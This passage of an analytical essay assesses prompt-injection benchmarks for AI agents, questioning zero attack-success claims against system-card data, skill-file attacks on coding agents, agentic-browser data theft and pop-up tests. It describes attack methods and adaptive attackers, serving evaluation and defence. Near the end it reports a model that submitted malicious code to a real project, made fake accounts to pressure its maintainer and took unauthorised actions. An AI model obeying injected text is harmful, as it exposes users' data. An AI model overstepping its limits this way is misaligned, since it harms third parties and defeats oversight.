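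Rescoring from saved records would be especially useful for withdrawn models. It would also have suited the bank task, where only a number in the scorer needed correcting. A benchmark's name is still not enough to identify it, since the "Hard" subset of WebArena Verified has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract and 258 in the documentation.

Corrections to a test can be disclosed in a simple list. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update to a test of workplace agents, lists what changed and often how many tasks each change affected. One fix corrected a date calculation that was off by a day, and another affected 56 tasks involving charts. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also published new baseline results alongside the corrected versions of the prompt injection benchmarks they repaired. Without new baselines, a reader can't tell whether a later score differs because of the agent or the repair.

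### Withdrawn models and the audit of six studies

A withdrawn model is harder to deal with because only its provider can restore it. To explain the gap between his zero attack-success rate and the high rates in earlier studies, Saban would ideally have tried his attacks on the models from those studies. If they worked, the newer models must be more resistant. If they failed, his attacks were probably weaker than the originals. He could not run this test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and his results can't fully separate the two explanations.

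He therefore audited six studies to see whether anyone could still reproduce them. They are WASP, TRAP, RedTeamCUA, RL-Hammer (which trains a model to write attacks by trial and error), MUZZLE (an automated system for attacking web agents) and a 2024 study of pop-ups. The table gives his findings as of April 2026.

| Study | Target models | Still available? | Attack text released? | Reproducible? |
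|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, as an older model; no | No | Only with its attacker model |
| WASP | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | No |
| TRAP | Six models | Some | No | Partly |
| RedTeamCUA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Yes; no | No | No |
| MUZZLE | Various | Some | No | Partly |
| Pop-ups | GPT-4o | Yes, as an older model | Partly | Partly |

Saban's table does not support his conclusion that four of the six combine a retired model with unreleased attack text, so that their results can never be fully reproduced. Only WASP has a plain "no" in both columns. He reaches four only by including TRAP, RedTeamCUA and MUZZLE, for which at least some of the models were still available. RL-Hammer would also qualify under that looser rule, making five, but he treats it separately because its attacker model is public.

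The entry for RedTeamCUA is also uncertain. The table lists Claude 4.5 Sonnet as unavailable in that row but as available in the row on Anthropic's own tests. Saban writes in an appendix that both of RedTeamCUA's models were still accessible, but elsewhere that Anthropic had retired the whole Claude 3 family, which would include Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Other researchers' work also casts doubt on the column about attack text. Nikolić and colleagues reported findings on WASP's original attacks, and the Qwen team reported results on RedTeamCUA. Both would be hard to explain if the attacks were not available in some form. The audit still identifies a real problem, because nobody can repeat WASP's result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the model. But the evidence for the problem is weaker than "four of six" suggests.

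A team can avoid some of the damage by running the old and new models side by side while both are available, so that later readers can relate the results of one to the other. It can also include a model whose weights anyone can download and keep, so that at least one target remains available. Saban recommends that researchers name the exact version of each model and release either the full attack text or the model that generates it.

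### Attacks that have become familiar

Releasing the attack text makes a result easier to check, but it also lets AI companies train their models on it. The attacks may then stop working without the models becoming much better at resisting new ones. Publishing attacks is also a security risk. Saban argues that the risk is low for his own templates because they fail against current models, but that doesn't apply to attacks that still succeed. One compromise is to publish some of the attacks and give the rest only to trusted testers, who can compare results on the two sets. If a later model resists the published attacks much better than the private ones, familiarity with the published attacks is a likely reason.

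Another option is to replace the whole set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company retired a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so the results could no longer distinguish one model from the next. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic also ran the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the new set, which keeps the two models comparable despite the change of benchmark. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5.

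A new set of attacks has its own biases. Anthropic warns that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because competitors had developed their attacks against that model and others. The set will also go out of date as companies train on similar attacks, and Anthropic says any fixed collection of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

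## Does a zero hold against attackers who adapt and retry?

An attacker whose false notice fails can post another one based on what went wrong. Someone who revises an attack after seeing how the agent responds is called an adaptive attacker. A static attack involves neither retrying nor revising. Most of the tests described so far gave each attack one to three tries, with no revision in between, so a zero from them may not hold against a persistent attacker.

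### The chance that one of several attempts works

ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent probability $p$ of success, the formula for repeated exposures applies, with $k$ attempts in place of $m$ exposures:

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

When $p$ is 5%, ten attempts succeed at least once in 40% of scenarios, and a hundred attempts in more than 99%.

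Scenarios are rarely equally difficult, though. If there are $m$ scenarios and an attempt on scenario $i$ has probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

An average attack-success rate of 5% could mean that every scenario has a 5% risk per attempt, or that one scenario in ten has a 50% risk and the others have none. With ten attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed in about 40% of scenarios in the first case but only about 10% in the second, because retrying doesn't help where the risk is zero.

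To estimate ASR@k, a team can run each scenario $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the successes, $c$. Putting $c/n$ into the formula for independent attempts gives an answer that is too low on average. An unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, asks how often $k$ runs picked at random from the $n$ would include a success:

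$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs from $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of picks that contain no success. If one run in ten succeeded and the attacker gets five tries, 126 of the 252 possible picks contain no success, so the estimate is 50%. The simpler calculation gives 41%. The team then averages the estimates over all its scenarios.

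If no run succeeds, the estimate is zero for every $k$ up to $n$, and the formula is undefined for larger $k$. The formula also treats the runs as interchangeable, which is wrong for an adaptive attacker, whose tenth attempt builds on nine failures. To measure ASR@10 for that attacker, a team has to let the attacker start fresh on each scenario and make ten attempts in sequence.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, measured an ASR for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the ASR would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. For example, if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, close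 to the measured results.

Other mixes would fit too, and a thousand attempts might break some of the scenarios that survived a hundred. But the example shows why extrapolating from a single-attempt rate is unreliable. When risks differ between scenarios, the formula for equal risks overstates how many an attacker can break by retrying.

The attacks in this benchmark came from a public arena where thousands of people refine attacks on leading models. Anthropic reports in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 that Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. People had adapted these attacks, but not to the model being tested, so a hundred attempts in this benchmark are a hundred ready-made attacks.

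The same card gives Opus 4.5 a rate of only 16.5% at a hundred attempts. By then Anthropic had stopped reporting attacks from the user and had worked with Gray Swan to correct grading errors. The model had not changed, so the fall from 63% must come from the test and its settings.

### Attempts and scenarios in Anthropic's browser test

The same runs can also give two very different rates, depending on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes an automated attacker that produced ten different attacks for each of 389 browser scenarios. With safeguards and extended thinking (extra reasoning before the model acts) both off, 16.23% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, and at least one of the ten worked in 49.36% of scenarios. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.29% and 1.29%.

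Saban cites the drop in broken scenarios as evidence that newer models are safer. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 faced the same kind of attacker with the same number of tries, so the drop shows a large improvement against that attacker. Safeguards lowered the share of broken scenarios further, to 2.06% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.51% for Sonnet 4.6. Most of Sonnet 4.5's protection therefore came from the safeguards, whereas Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly all of these attacks without them.

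In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 had an attack-success rate of 13.8%. Anthropic notes beside the chart that this is a share of the attacks the model encountered, so the figure to compare it with is 16.23%, not 49.36%.

### Zeros that did not last

During 2026, Anthropic strengthened the attackers in its desktop, coding and browser tests because attack-success rates against its models were at or near zero. It then retested some of the same models. All rates below are with extended thinking on and safeguards off.

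| Model and setting | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, desktop | 0% | 28.0% at one attempt, 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop | 0% | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, coding tools | 0% at 200 attempts | 12.7% at one attempt, 90.0% at 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, browser | 1.29% of scenarios at ten attempts | 76.0% of scenarios at ten attempts |

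The desktop and coding attacks came from Shade, an automated tool made by Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. The desktop test has 14 scenarios, so 78.6% means that Shade's attacks succeeded in 11 of them. Safeguards reduced the rates for Opus 4.6 to 9.7% after one attempt and 57.1% after 200, when attacks still succeeded in eight scenarios.

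Sonnet 4.6's zero in the original coding test reflected the limits of the attack tool, Shade, as much as the strength of the model. With extended thinking on, the model withstood 200 attempts per scenario, both with and without safeguards. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that Shade could not find successful attacks on the company's latest models without further training. Gray Swan therefore trained a stronger version against several earlier models, and it succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios.

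The browser result matters most for Saban's study because Sonnet 4.6 is one of the two models that produced his zero. Professional testers looked for new attacks in more complex web environments, and Anthropic turned the results into 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of attempts without safeguards and 23.6% with them. At least one attempt succeeded in 76.0% of scenarios without safeguards and 46.5% with them. Saban used static attacks, so his zero does not extend to attacks written by skilled people who can revise them.

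These comparisons probably overstate what most attackers could do. Gray Swan trained the new coding attacker against Sonnet 4.6, among other models, and Anthropic then tested it on the same 40 scenarios used for training. The desktop scenarios are simplified, and the agent can always find the planted text. In the browser test, the environments changed along with the attacks, so better attacks may not explain the whole increase.

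The ASR at 200 attempts is also coarse, because each of the 14 desktop scenarios adds 7.1 percentage points if it is breached at least once. For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, the rate rose from 50.0% to 57.1% when Anthropic turned its safeguards on, because one scenario had no successful attacks in 200 attempts without safeguards and one in 200 with them. Safeguards lowered the single-attempt rate from 7.14% to 5.11%, so they probably didn't make the agent more vulnerable. The scenario was probably vulnerable without safeguards too, but 200 attempts were too few to show it.

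### How many attempts does a real attacker get?

Anthropic argues in the Opus 5 system card that real attackers, unlike its testers, don't know exactly how the target is set up and become easier to detect with repeated attempts. On the staff website, an employee or administrator might well remove the third false notice before an attacker could post a tenth.

Attackers can avoid some of this. Many of these agents are public products, so an attacker could practise privately before posting anything. A single planted text on a public page can also reach every agent that visits, as Anthropic points out. If 10,000 agents read a text that works 0.2% of the time, about 20 will obey it. The single-attempt rate better indicates how many users such an attack would harm, while ASR@k is more useful to a company that expects someone to target it repeatedly.

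### Claude Opus 5's zero in 129 scenarios

Anthropic's best-known zero comes from the browser test in the Opus 5 card. The test again has 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and a program checks whether each attack succeeded. Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, with and without "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode scans what the agent reads for likely injections and blocks actions that look dangerous.

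No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, with or without extended thinking. The results with extended thinking on show how much of this was due to the safeguards:

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
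| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

With the safeguards off, attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, but none succeeded against either model in auto mode, so the zero is mainly evidence about auto mode. For a developer who uses Opus 5 without auto mode, the relevant figure is the 3.70% success rate. Neither figure quite fits someone who uses Claude Cowork with auto mode off, because Cowork always scans for injections and Anthropic removed that scanning for the comparison.

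Successful attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards were also concentrated in a few scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 3.70% chance of success, ten attempts at each scenario would break about 40 scenarios, but they broke only 11. In those 11, more than 40% of attempts worked. A user whose work resembles one of them would depend almost entirely on the safeguards.

Anthropic includes this browser test among its evaluations of adaptive attackers, but the attacks had probably not been adapted to Opus 5. The card's results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards exactly match those in Opus 4.8's own card, which suggests that Anthropic reused the attacks. The testers had developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warned at the time that they might miss weaknesses specific to other models. If the attacks were reused, the zero shows that Opus 5 in auto mode stops strong attacks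 written for another model. It doesn't measure what the same testers could achieve with a week to attack Opus 5 and auto mode directly.

Anthropic ran a test of that kind for Opus 4.8. Expert attackers competed for prizes over one week in 12 scenarios, four each for browsing, coding and other tools, without knowing which models they faced. The Claude models ran without the extra protections used in products. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 4.6 but worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card in July 2026. The contest would provide stronger evidence than another fixed set of attacks because, in Anthropic's experience, human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do.

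Even for attacks like those in the test, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate after 129 scenarios with no successes is 2.3% per scenario. The 1,290 attempts would give a much lower bound if they were independent, but they are not, because successes without safeguards were concentrated in certain scenarios. Opus 4.8 without extended thinking had no successful attacks with the safeguards Anthropic used in May, but one in auto mode in July. One success in 1,290 attempts may be chance, but it shows that the earlier zero did not mean attacks could never succeed.

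Anthropic designed the two parts of auto mode to fail independently. If each missed 5% of attacks, both would miss 0.25% if their failures were independent, but as many as 5% if the same attacks got past both. A test in which no attack succeeds can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Anthropic doesn't report with these results how often auto mode blocks harmless actions, so its effect on benign utility is unclear.

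News coverage of the two cards shows how easily readers can miss these conditions. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged, which is Opus 4.8's rate per attempt. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero. Opus 5 is much more resistant than Opus 4.8, but the fall from 31.5% to zero reflects both a better model and added safeguards. With safeguards off for both models, the rate fell from 31.5% to 3.70%.

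Opus 5 did not reach a zero attack-success rate against attackers with 200 attempts per scenario. With extended thinking on, the Shade attacker succeeded in one of the 14 desktop scenarios, both with and without Anthropic's scanning for injections. In the coding test, it succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios without scanning and 4 with it. These are large improvements on Opus 4.8, although the coding attacker had trained on earlier models rather than on Opus 5.

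Newer models need their own tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse.

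We can't assume that Fable 5.2 matches Opus 5's zero, or even that it improves on earlier Mythos models. Attacks in the 129 browser scenarios succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards, but in 29.7% against its successor, Mythos 5. Yet when Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

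### Results for OpenAI's and Google's models

Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which replaced the one Anthropic retired, allows a rough comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. Its attacks come from a past competition, so they don't adapt to the model being tested.

| Model | ASR at 15 attempts |
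|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol's rate rose to 20.0% with 15 attempts, but it would have reached 38% if the attempts were independent and the risk were the same in every scenario. As with Opus 4.5, the attacks seem to work repeatedly in some scenarios and hardly at all in others.

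Anthropic published these results, so it had an interest in how they looked. However, it tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. That difference would tend to favor its competitors. The table omits Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 cover known attacks, so they don't measure how well the model resists attackers who adapt. Saban quotes OpenAI's announcement about protecting the Atlas browser, in which the company called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

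### Saban's automated search

To test his view that optimised wording explains the high rates in earlier studies, Saban added an automated attacker to his own.

The attacker was a simple search taken from AutoInject, a published system for generating prompt injections. It started from five of Saban's hand-written attacks and tried to improve them on two tasks, the leave request and an email reply. Each pairing of a task with an attack got up to five tries against each model:

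$$2 \times 5 \times 5 \times 2 = 100$$

None of the 100 episodes succeeded, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with GPT-5.4. The whole search cost about $10.

Five tries is very few for a search, compared with the 200 per scenario that Anthropic's attackers had on desktops. Shade had also learned from earlier targets. Counted by scenario, Saban's result is zero successes in 20 pairings of task, attack and model, so the upper bound on ASR@5 is about 14% even if the pairings are independent. GPT-5.4 had also failed to complete any email replies in Phase 9, so half of its search may have used a task it could not finish.

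The scoring was a bigger problem. Each attack scored one if the agent obeyed it and zero if it did not, and the search kept a change only if the score improved. Because all 100 of these episodes scored zero, the scores gave no information about which changes brought an attack closer to success. Although the search was designed to adapt, in effect it tried random variations on attacks that had already failed. A score that also recorded partial progress, such as an agent starting to obey and then stopping, might have guided the search.

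Saban acknowledges most of these limits. He says the result doesn't show that trained attackers would fail, and he considers AutoInject's full version, which trains a language model to write the attacks, the most likely to raise the success rate above zero. But he describes the search as a "ceiling" on what such an attacker can do within the budget, and elsewhere as the floor for this family of attackers. The second description is more accurate, because he used the least resource-intensive version he could find.

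### Does optimised wording explain the high published rates?

The automated search's failure is slight evidence against Saban's explanation that optimised wording separates his zero from the published rates. If he were right, an optimising attacker should have had a better chance than his hand-written attacks. The evidence is only slight because the search was so weak. Saban argues that the failure supports his explanation even more strongly than success would have, but the two outcomes can't both support it.

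The best evidence for Saban's view comes from RL-Hammer, the program that learns to write attacks by trial and error. He reports that its attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are high rates for optimised attacks, but they also show that the success of the same method depends heavily on the model. In Anthropic's browser test, the rate also fell sharply between two generations of Sonnet facing the same kind of attacker.

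Some attacks also had high success rates without being optimised in this way, including RedTeamCUA's static attacks on Claude 4.6 Opus. RedTeamCUA's tasks, attacker goals and setting all differ from Saban's, and any of these differences could affect the success rate as much as wording does. Professional human testers found the new browser attacks, so an attack can defeat Sonnet 4.6 without coming from reinforcement learning.

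The evidence supports a broader claim than Saban's: effort and feedback make attacks much more effective, whether a person or a program does the work. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that an adaptive method succeeded on tests where single-step attacks had scored zero.

To isolate the effect of wording, a team would have to keep Saban's sites, tasks, attacker goals and models, and change only how the attacks are written. It could give a fully trained attacker and a group of skilled people the same number of attempts, and include an older model that both can defeat as a positive control. If the trained attacker succeeded where the people failed, that would be good evidence for Saban's explanation. If both succeeded, the limited effort behind his attacks would explain his zero better than the fact that they were written by hand.

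## Does a low rate in one setting carry over to another?

Saban's browser tests recorded no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. He also attacked both models while they worked as coding agents, with the attack text in a file of instructions instead of a web page, and these attacks often succeeded. One hand-written attack succeeded in all 40 episodes against Sonnet 4.6, and another succeeded in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4.

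### The same models in coding tools

The coding results come from SkillBench, a benchmark that Saban released with his browser tests. Coding agents can load skill files, which explain how to do a type of task and often include commands to run. Developers get these files from marketplaces, public code repositories and colleagues. In SkillBench, the developer makes an ordinary request, such as saving and uploading recent changes, but an attacker has written the skill file. The attack succeeds if the agent causes the specific harm the attacker wanted, such as sending the developer's passwords or code to an outsider.

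| Model | Browser (attacked episodes) | Strongest coding method | All coding methods tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0/80 | 40/40 (100%) | 40/120 (33.3%), three methods |
| GPT-5.4 | 0/56 | 79/100 (79%) | 227/340 (66.8%), six methods |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not tested | 96/100 (96%) | 264/300 (88.0%) |

The average for Sonnet 4.6 combines one method that succeeded in all 40 of its episodes with two that failed in all 80 of theirs. One of the two that failed was the method that worked best against GPT-5.4, so a team that had tried only that method on Sonnet 4.6 would have reported a zero attack success rate (ASR) for coding as well.

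Saban gives a 95% interval of 25.0% to 42.5% for the 33.3% success rate, treating the 120 episodes as independent. But one method succeeded in all 40 of its runs and the other two never did, so the test is closer to three trials with one success, for which the 95% interval is about 1% to 91%. The 40 successes are strong evidence about one skill file, but three methods are too few to estimate how often a new one would work.

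### Does only the surface differ?

Saban's two tests differed in several ways besides the surface, although he writes that the surface is "the one thing that moves" because the models, the date and the general type of attack stayed the same.

One difference is the scorer, since the browser harness looked for canaries while a language model judged the coding episodes. Saban relabelled 5% of the episodes the judge marked as successes and 5% of those it marked as failures, and agreed with the judge at least 90% of the time in each group. Even if a tenth of the recorded successes were wrong, the best method against GPT-5.4 would still have worked about 71% of the time, so scoring errors can't explain the gap.

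Saban may also have put more work into the coding attacks than the browser attacks. SkillBench contains 54 methods with version numbers from 1 to 54, and he describes one as "optimized" and another as derived from an earlier method. He says no automated program optimised the coding attacks, but he may have written later versions after seeing how agents responded to earlier ones. If so, the coding attacks were adaptive, whereas his browser attacks were static.

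He calls the methods he reports a representative subset but doesn't explain how he chose them. If he picked the most promising of the 54, the averages of 33.3% and 66.8% overstate how well a typical method works. But selection can't explain the 40 out of 40, because a method that worked half the time would have about one chance in a trillion of producing that result.

The two settings differ most in what the agent is supposed to do with the text. A notice on a web page is information, so an agent can usually ignore any orders in it. A skill file exists to give the agent instructions, so the agent has to follow most of the file while rejecting the harmful part. Saban replies that in both cases an outsider's text is trying to override a harmless request. He adds that such a large difference between the surfaces, if real, would only strengthen his claim that safety depends on the surface.

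His reply supports the conclusion that a browser result doesn't show how safe the same model is in coding tools, but not his explanation that AI companies have trained their models more heavily against browser attacks. Skill files might be harder to handle even with equal training. Another possible cause is that Anthropic's injection filters covered Saban's browser tests but not his coding tests.

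Anthropic's later tests with stronger attackers also make it hard to call the browser the safer surface. Without safeguards, single attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.7% of the time in the browser and 12.7% in coding tools, the reverse of Saban's order. The attacks and scenarios differed, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, whose rates ranged from 10.7% to 50% on two other benchmarks. A ranking of surfaces may therefore hold only for the attacks used to produce it.

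### Pop-ups and planted messages

Saban's zero rate did not carry over completely, even within the browser. The same two models started to pursue the attacker's goal six times in his 50 VPI-Bench episodes, where the attacks appeared on screen.

Pop-ups on imitation shopping, travel and news sites led to an attempt in 1 of 30 episodes (3.3%). Messages planted in an email inbox or a chat led to one in 5 of 20 (25%). These are rates of attempts, and a login page stopped most of those attempts, so the rates are not directly comparable with the 0/140.

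One attempt in 30 episodes doesn't establish Saban's conclusion that pop-up attacks of this kind are "effectively shut" on current models, because the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for the attempt rate is about 17%. The evidence that planted messages are more dangerous than pop-ups is somewhat better. If both had the same true attempt rate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 3% of the time. That calculation treats the episodes as independent, but they came from only five sites.

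An agent may be less likely to dismiss an inbox message than a pop-up, because reading messages is part of its task, whereas a pop-up interrupts it. On the staff website, the equivalent of the inbox message would be a false instruction in a manager's reply rather than in a banner. Seeing the agent ignore a hundred banners gives an employee little evidence about how it would treat that reply.

VPI-Bench earlier reported that attacks fully succeeded against Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet 51% to 100% of the time, depending on the site. Saban's 12% is lower even though it counts mere attempts, so the newer models appear considerably more resistant to these particular attacks.

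### When the user's own request leads to harm

A zero attack-success rate for prompt injection also doesn't cover harm from doing what the user asked. OS-Blind, Ding and colleagues' benchmark of 300 harmless requests, includes tasks such as logging in to a website that turns out to be a phishing page, or forwarding a document that contains confidential passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks, and the larger Claude 4.5 Opus in 48%.

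Suppose an employee gets an email asking them to confirm a leave balance, and tells the agent to log in through the link. The link leads to a fake copy of the staff website that collects passwords. If the agent logs in, it has followed only its user's instructions. An injection test measures whether the agent abandons the user's goal for someone else's, so this failure would not count towards the test's attack-success rate.

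The 73.0% is therefore compatible with Saban's zero. In his test, focusing on the user's request protects an agent, but the same focus could make it miss signs that the request itself has become dangerous. Ding and colleagues found that Claude usually refused in the first few steps, if it refused at all, and rarely reconsidered a task once it was underway. In many of their tasks, the danger becomes visible only partway through.

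The two studies also tested different models and counted successful attacks differently. Saban tested Sonnet 4.6, while Ding and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful if any run caused harm, so the rate for a single run would be lower unless all three runs always agreed.

The 50 pop-up tasks in OS-Blind are its closest match to Saban's test, because their planted text is meant to mislead the agent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicked the option that meant trusting the pop-up in at least one of three runs on 94% of these tasks, compared with 44% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Saban tested neither model, so these figures don't conflict with Saban's results, though they would conflict with a claim that all recent Claude models resist pop-ups.

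The rate rose to 92.7% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked inside CoAct-1, a multi-agent system. One model, the orchestrator, divides the user's request into smaller jobs and gives them to a second model, which operates the screen. Ding and colleagues argue that splitting the request hides its overall purpose. A job such as "attach this file and press send" gives the second model little reason to check what the file contains or who will receive it.

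The two setups differed in more than how the work was divided. In the system that scored 92.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the orchestrator and Claude only operated the screen. With Claude in both roles, the rate was about 91%, so the choice of orchestrator explains little of the increase. The number of steps may explain more. Claude had 15 steps when it worked alone, while CoAct-1 allowed up to five rounds of jobs with up to five steps per job, so some tasks that Claude would have left unfinished alone could have reached the harmful step.

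Anyone who builds a multi-agent system from a model that passed a safety test should test the whole system too. The model passed because it was given the full request, and within the system it may be given only part of it.

### Tests of models and tests of products

Most people use agents through products, which add permissions, memory, filters and access to accounts. These additions can make the product safer than the model alone, as Anthropic's safeguards did for Claude Opus 5. They can also introduce faults that a test of the model alone would miss, as with OpenClaw's handling of group chats.

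In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington examined whether the agents built into seven browsers respected the same-origin policy (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). This basic rule of web security prevents one website from reading or changing another site's content in the same browser, so a malicious page can't read a bank account open in another tab. An agent that can see both sites could carry information between them.

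The table shows three of the behaviors the researchers tested. The last column records whether the agent followed a page's instructions after the researchers had told it to.

| Browser | Reads content embedded from another site | Types into pages when the user asks | Followed the page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
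| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft between sites in ChatGPT Atlas. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also had the access needed for such a theft, but they had no working prompt injection for those three. The study did not measure attack-success rates, and its simple injection was not meant to be strong. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That reason is accurate, since the user in the demonstration tells the agent to obey the page.

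The study is more useful for showing how much damage a successful injection could do. The researchers ran Firefox AI Mode with Claude as its model. Firefox gave the model only the page's text and no way to act on the page, while Claude for Chrome could run code inside web pages. The same planted instruction could therefore be almost harmless in Firefox and serious in Claude for Chrome. An attack-success rate for Claude alone would not measure this difference.

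They also identified a risk that doesn't depend on injection. Some browsers save what the agent has read and use it in later conversations, so a false phone number from a fake bank page could reappear when the user asks how to contact the bank. Each of Saban's episodes covered a single session, so they could not have detected this harm.

Other work points to the same weakness. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks on several products, which it doesn't name because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) introduces a benchmark for same-origin violations and finds that the protection built into ordinary browsers doesn't stop agents from moving data between sites.

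The security company LayerX tested five AI browsers and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome with a malicious page presented as a game. All six leaked data, according to Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026), and most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of June.

Six out of six means that one attack worked at least once on each product, not that the ASR was 100%. LayerX may have needed many tries to develop the attack. The researchers also asked each agent to play and win the game, so the user's own request led the agent into the attack. That puts the test somewhere between prompt injection and OS-Blind. LayerX also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells browser protection.

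Some of the testing was also about eight months old when LayerX published it on June 29, 2026. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* reports that OpenAI's Atlas was marked as fixed after a disclosure on October 30, 2025. The demonstration still shows that these products could leak data when tested, but it can't show how often an ordinary user would meet such an attack or whether the current versions would fail.

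### Does an agent behave the same when it recognises a test?

An agent might resist an attack in a test because it suspects it is being tested. The best recent evidence comes from a case in which nobody was attacking the model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, with its cyber safeguards off.

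AISI researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common this behavior was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The researchers also read the models' reasoning to find out why they hadn't tried in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
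|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

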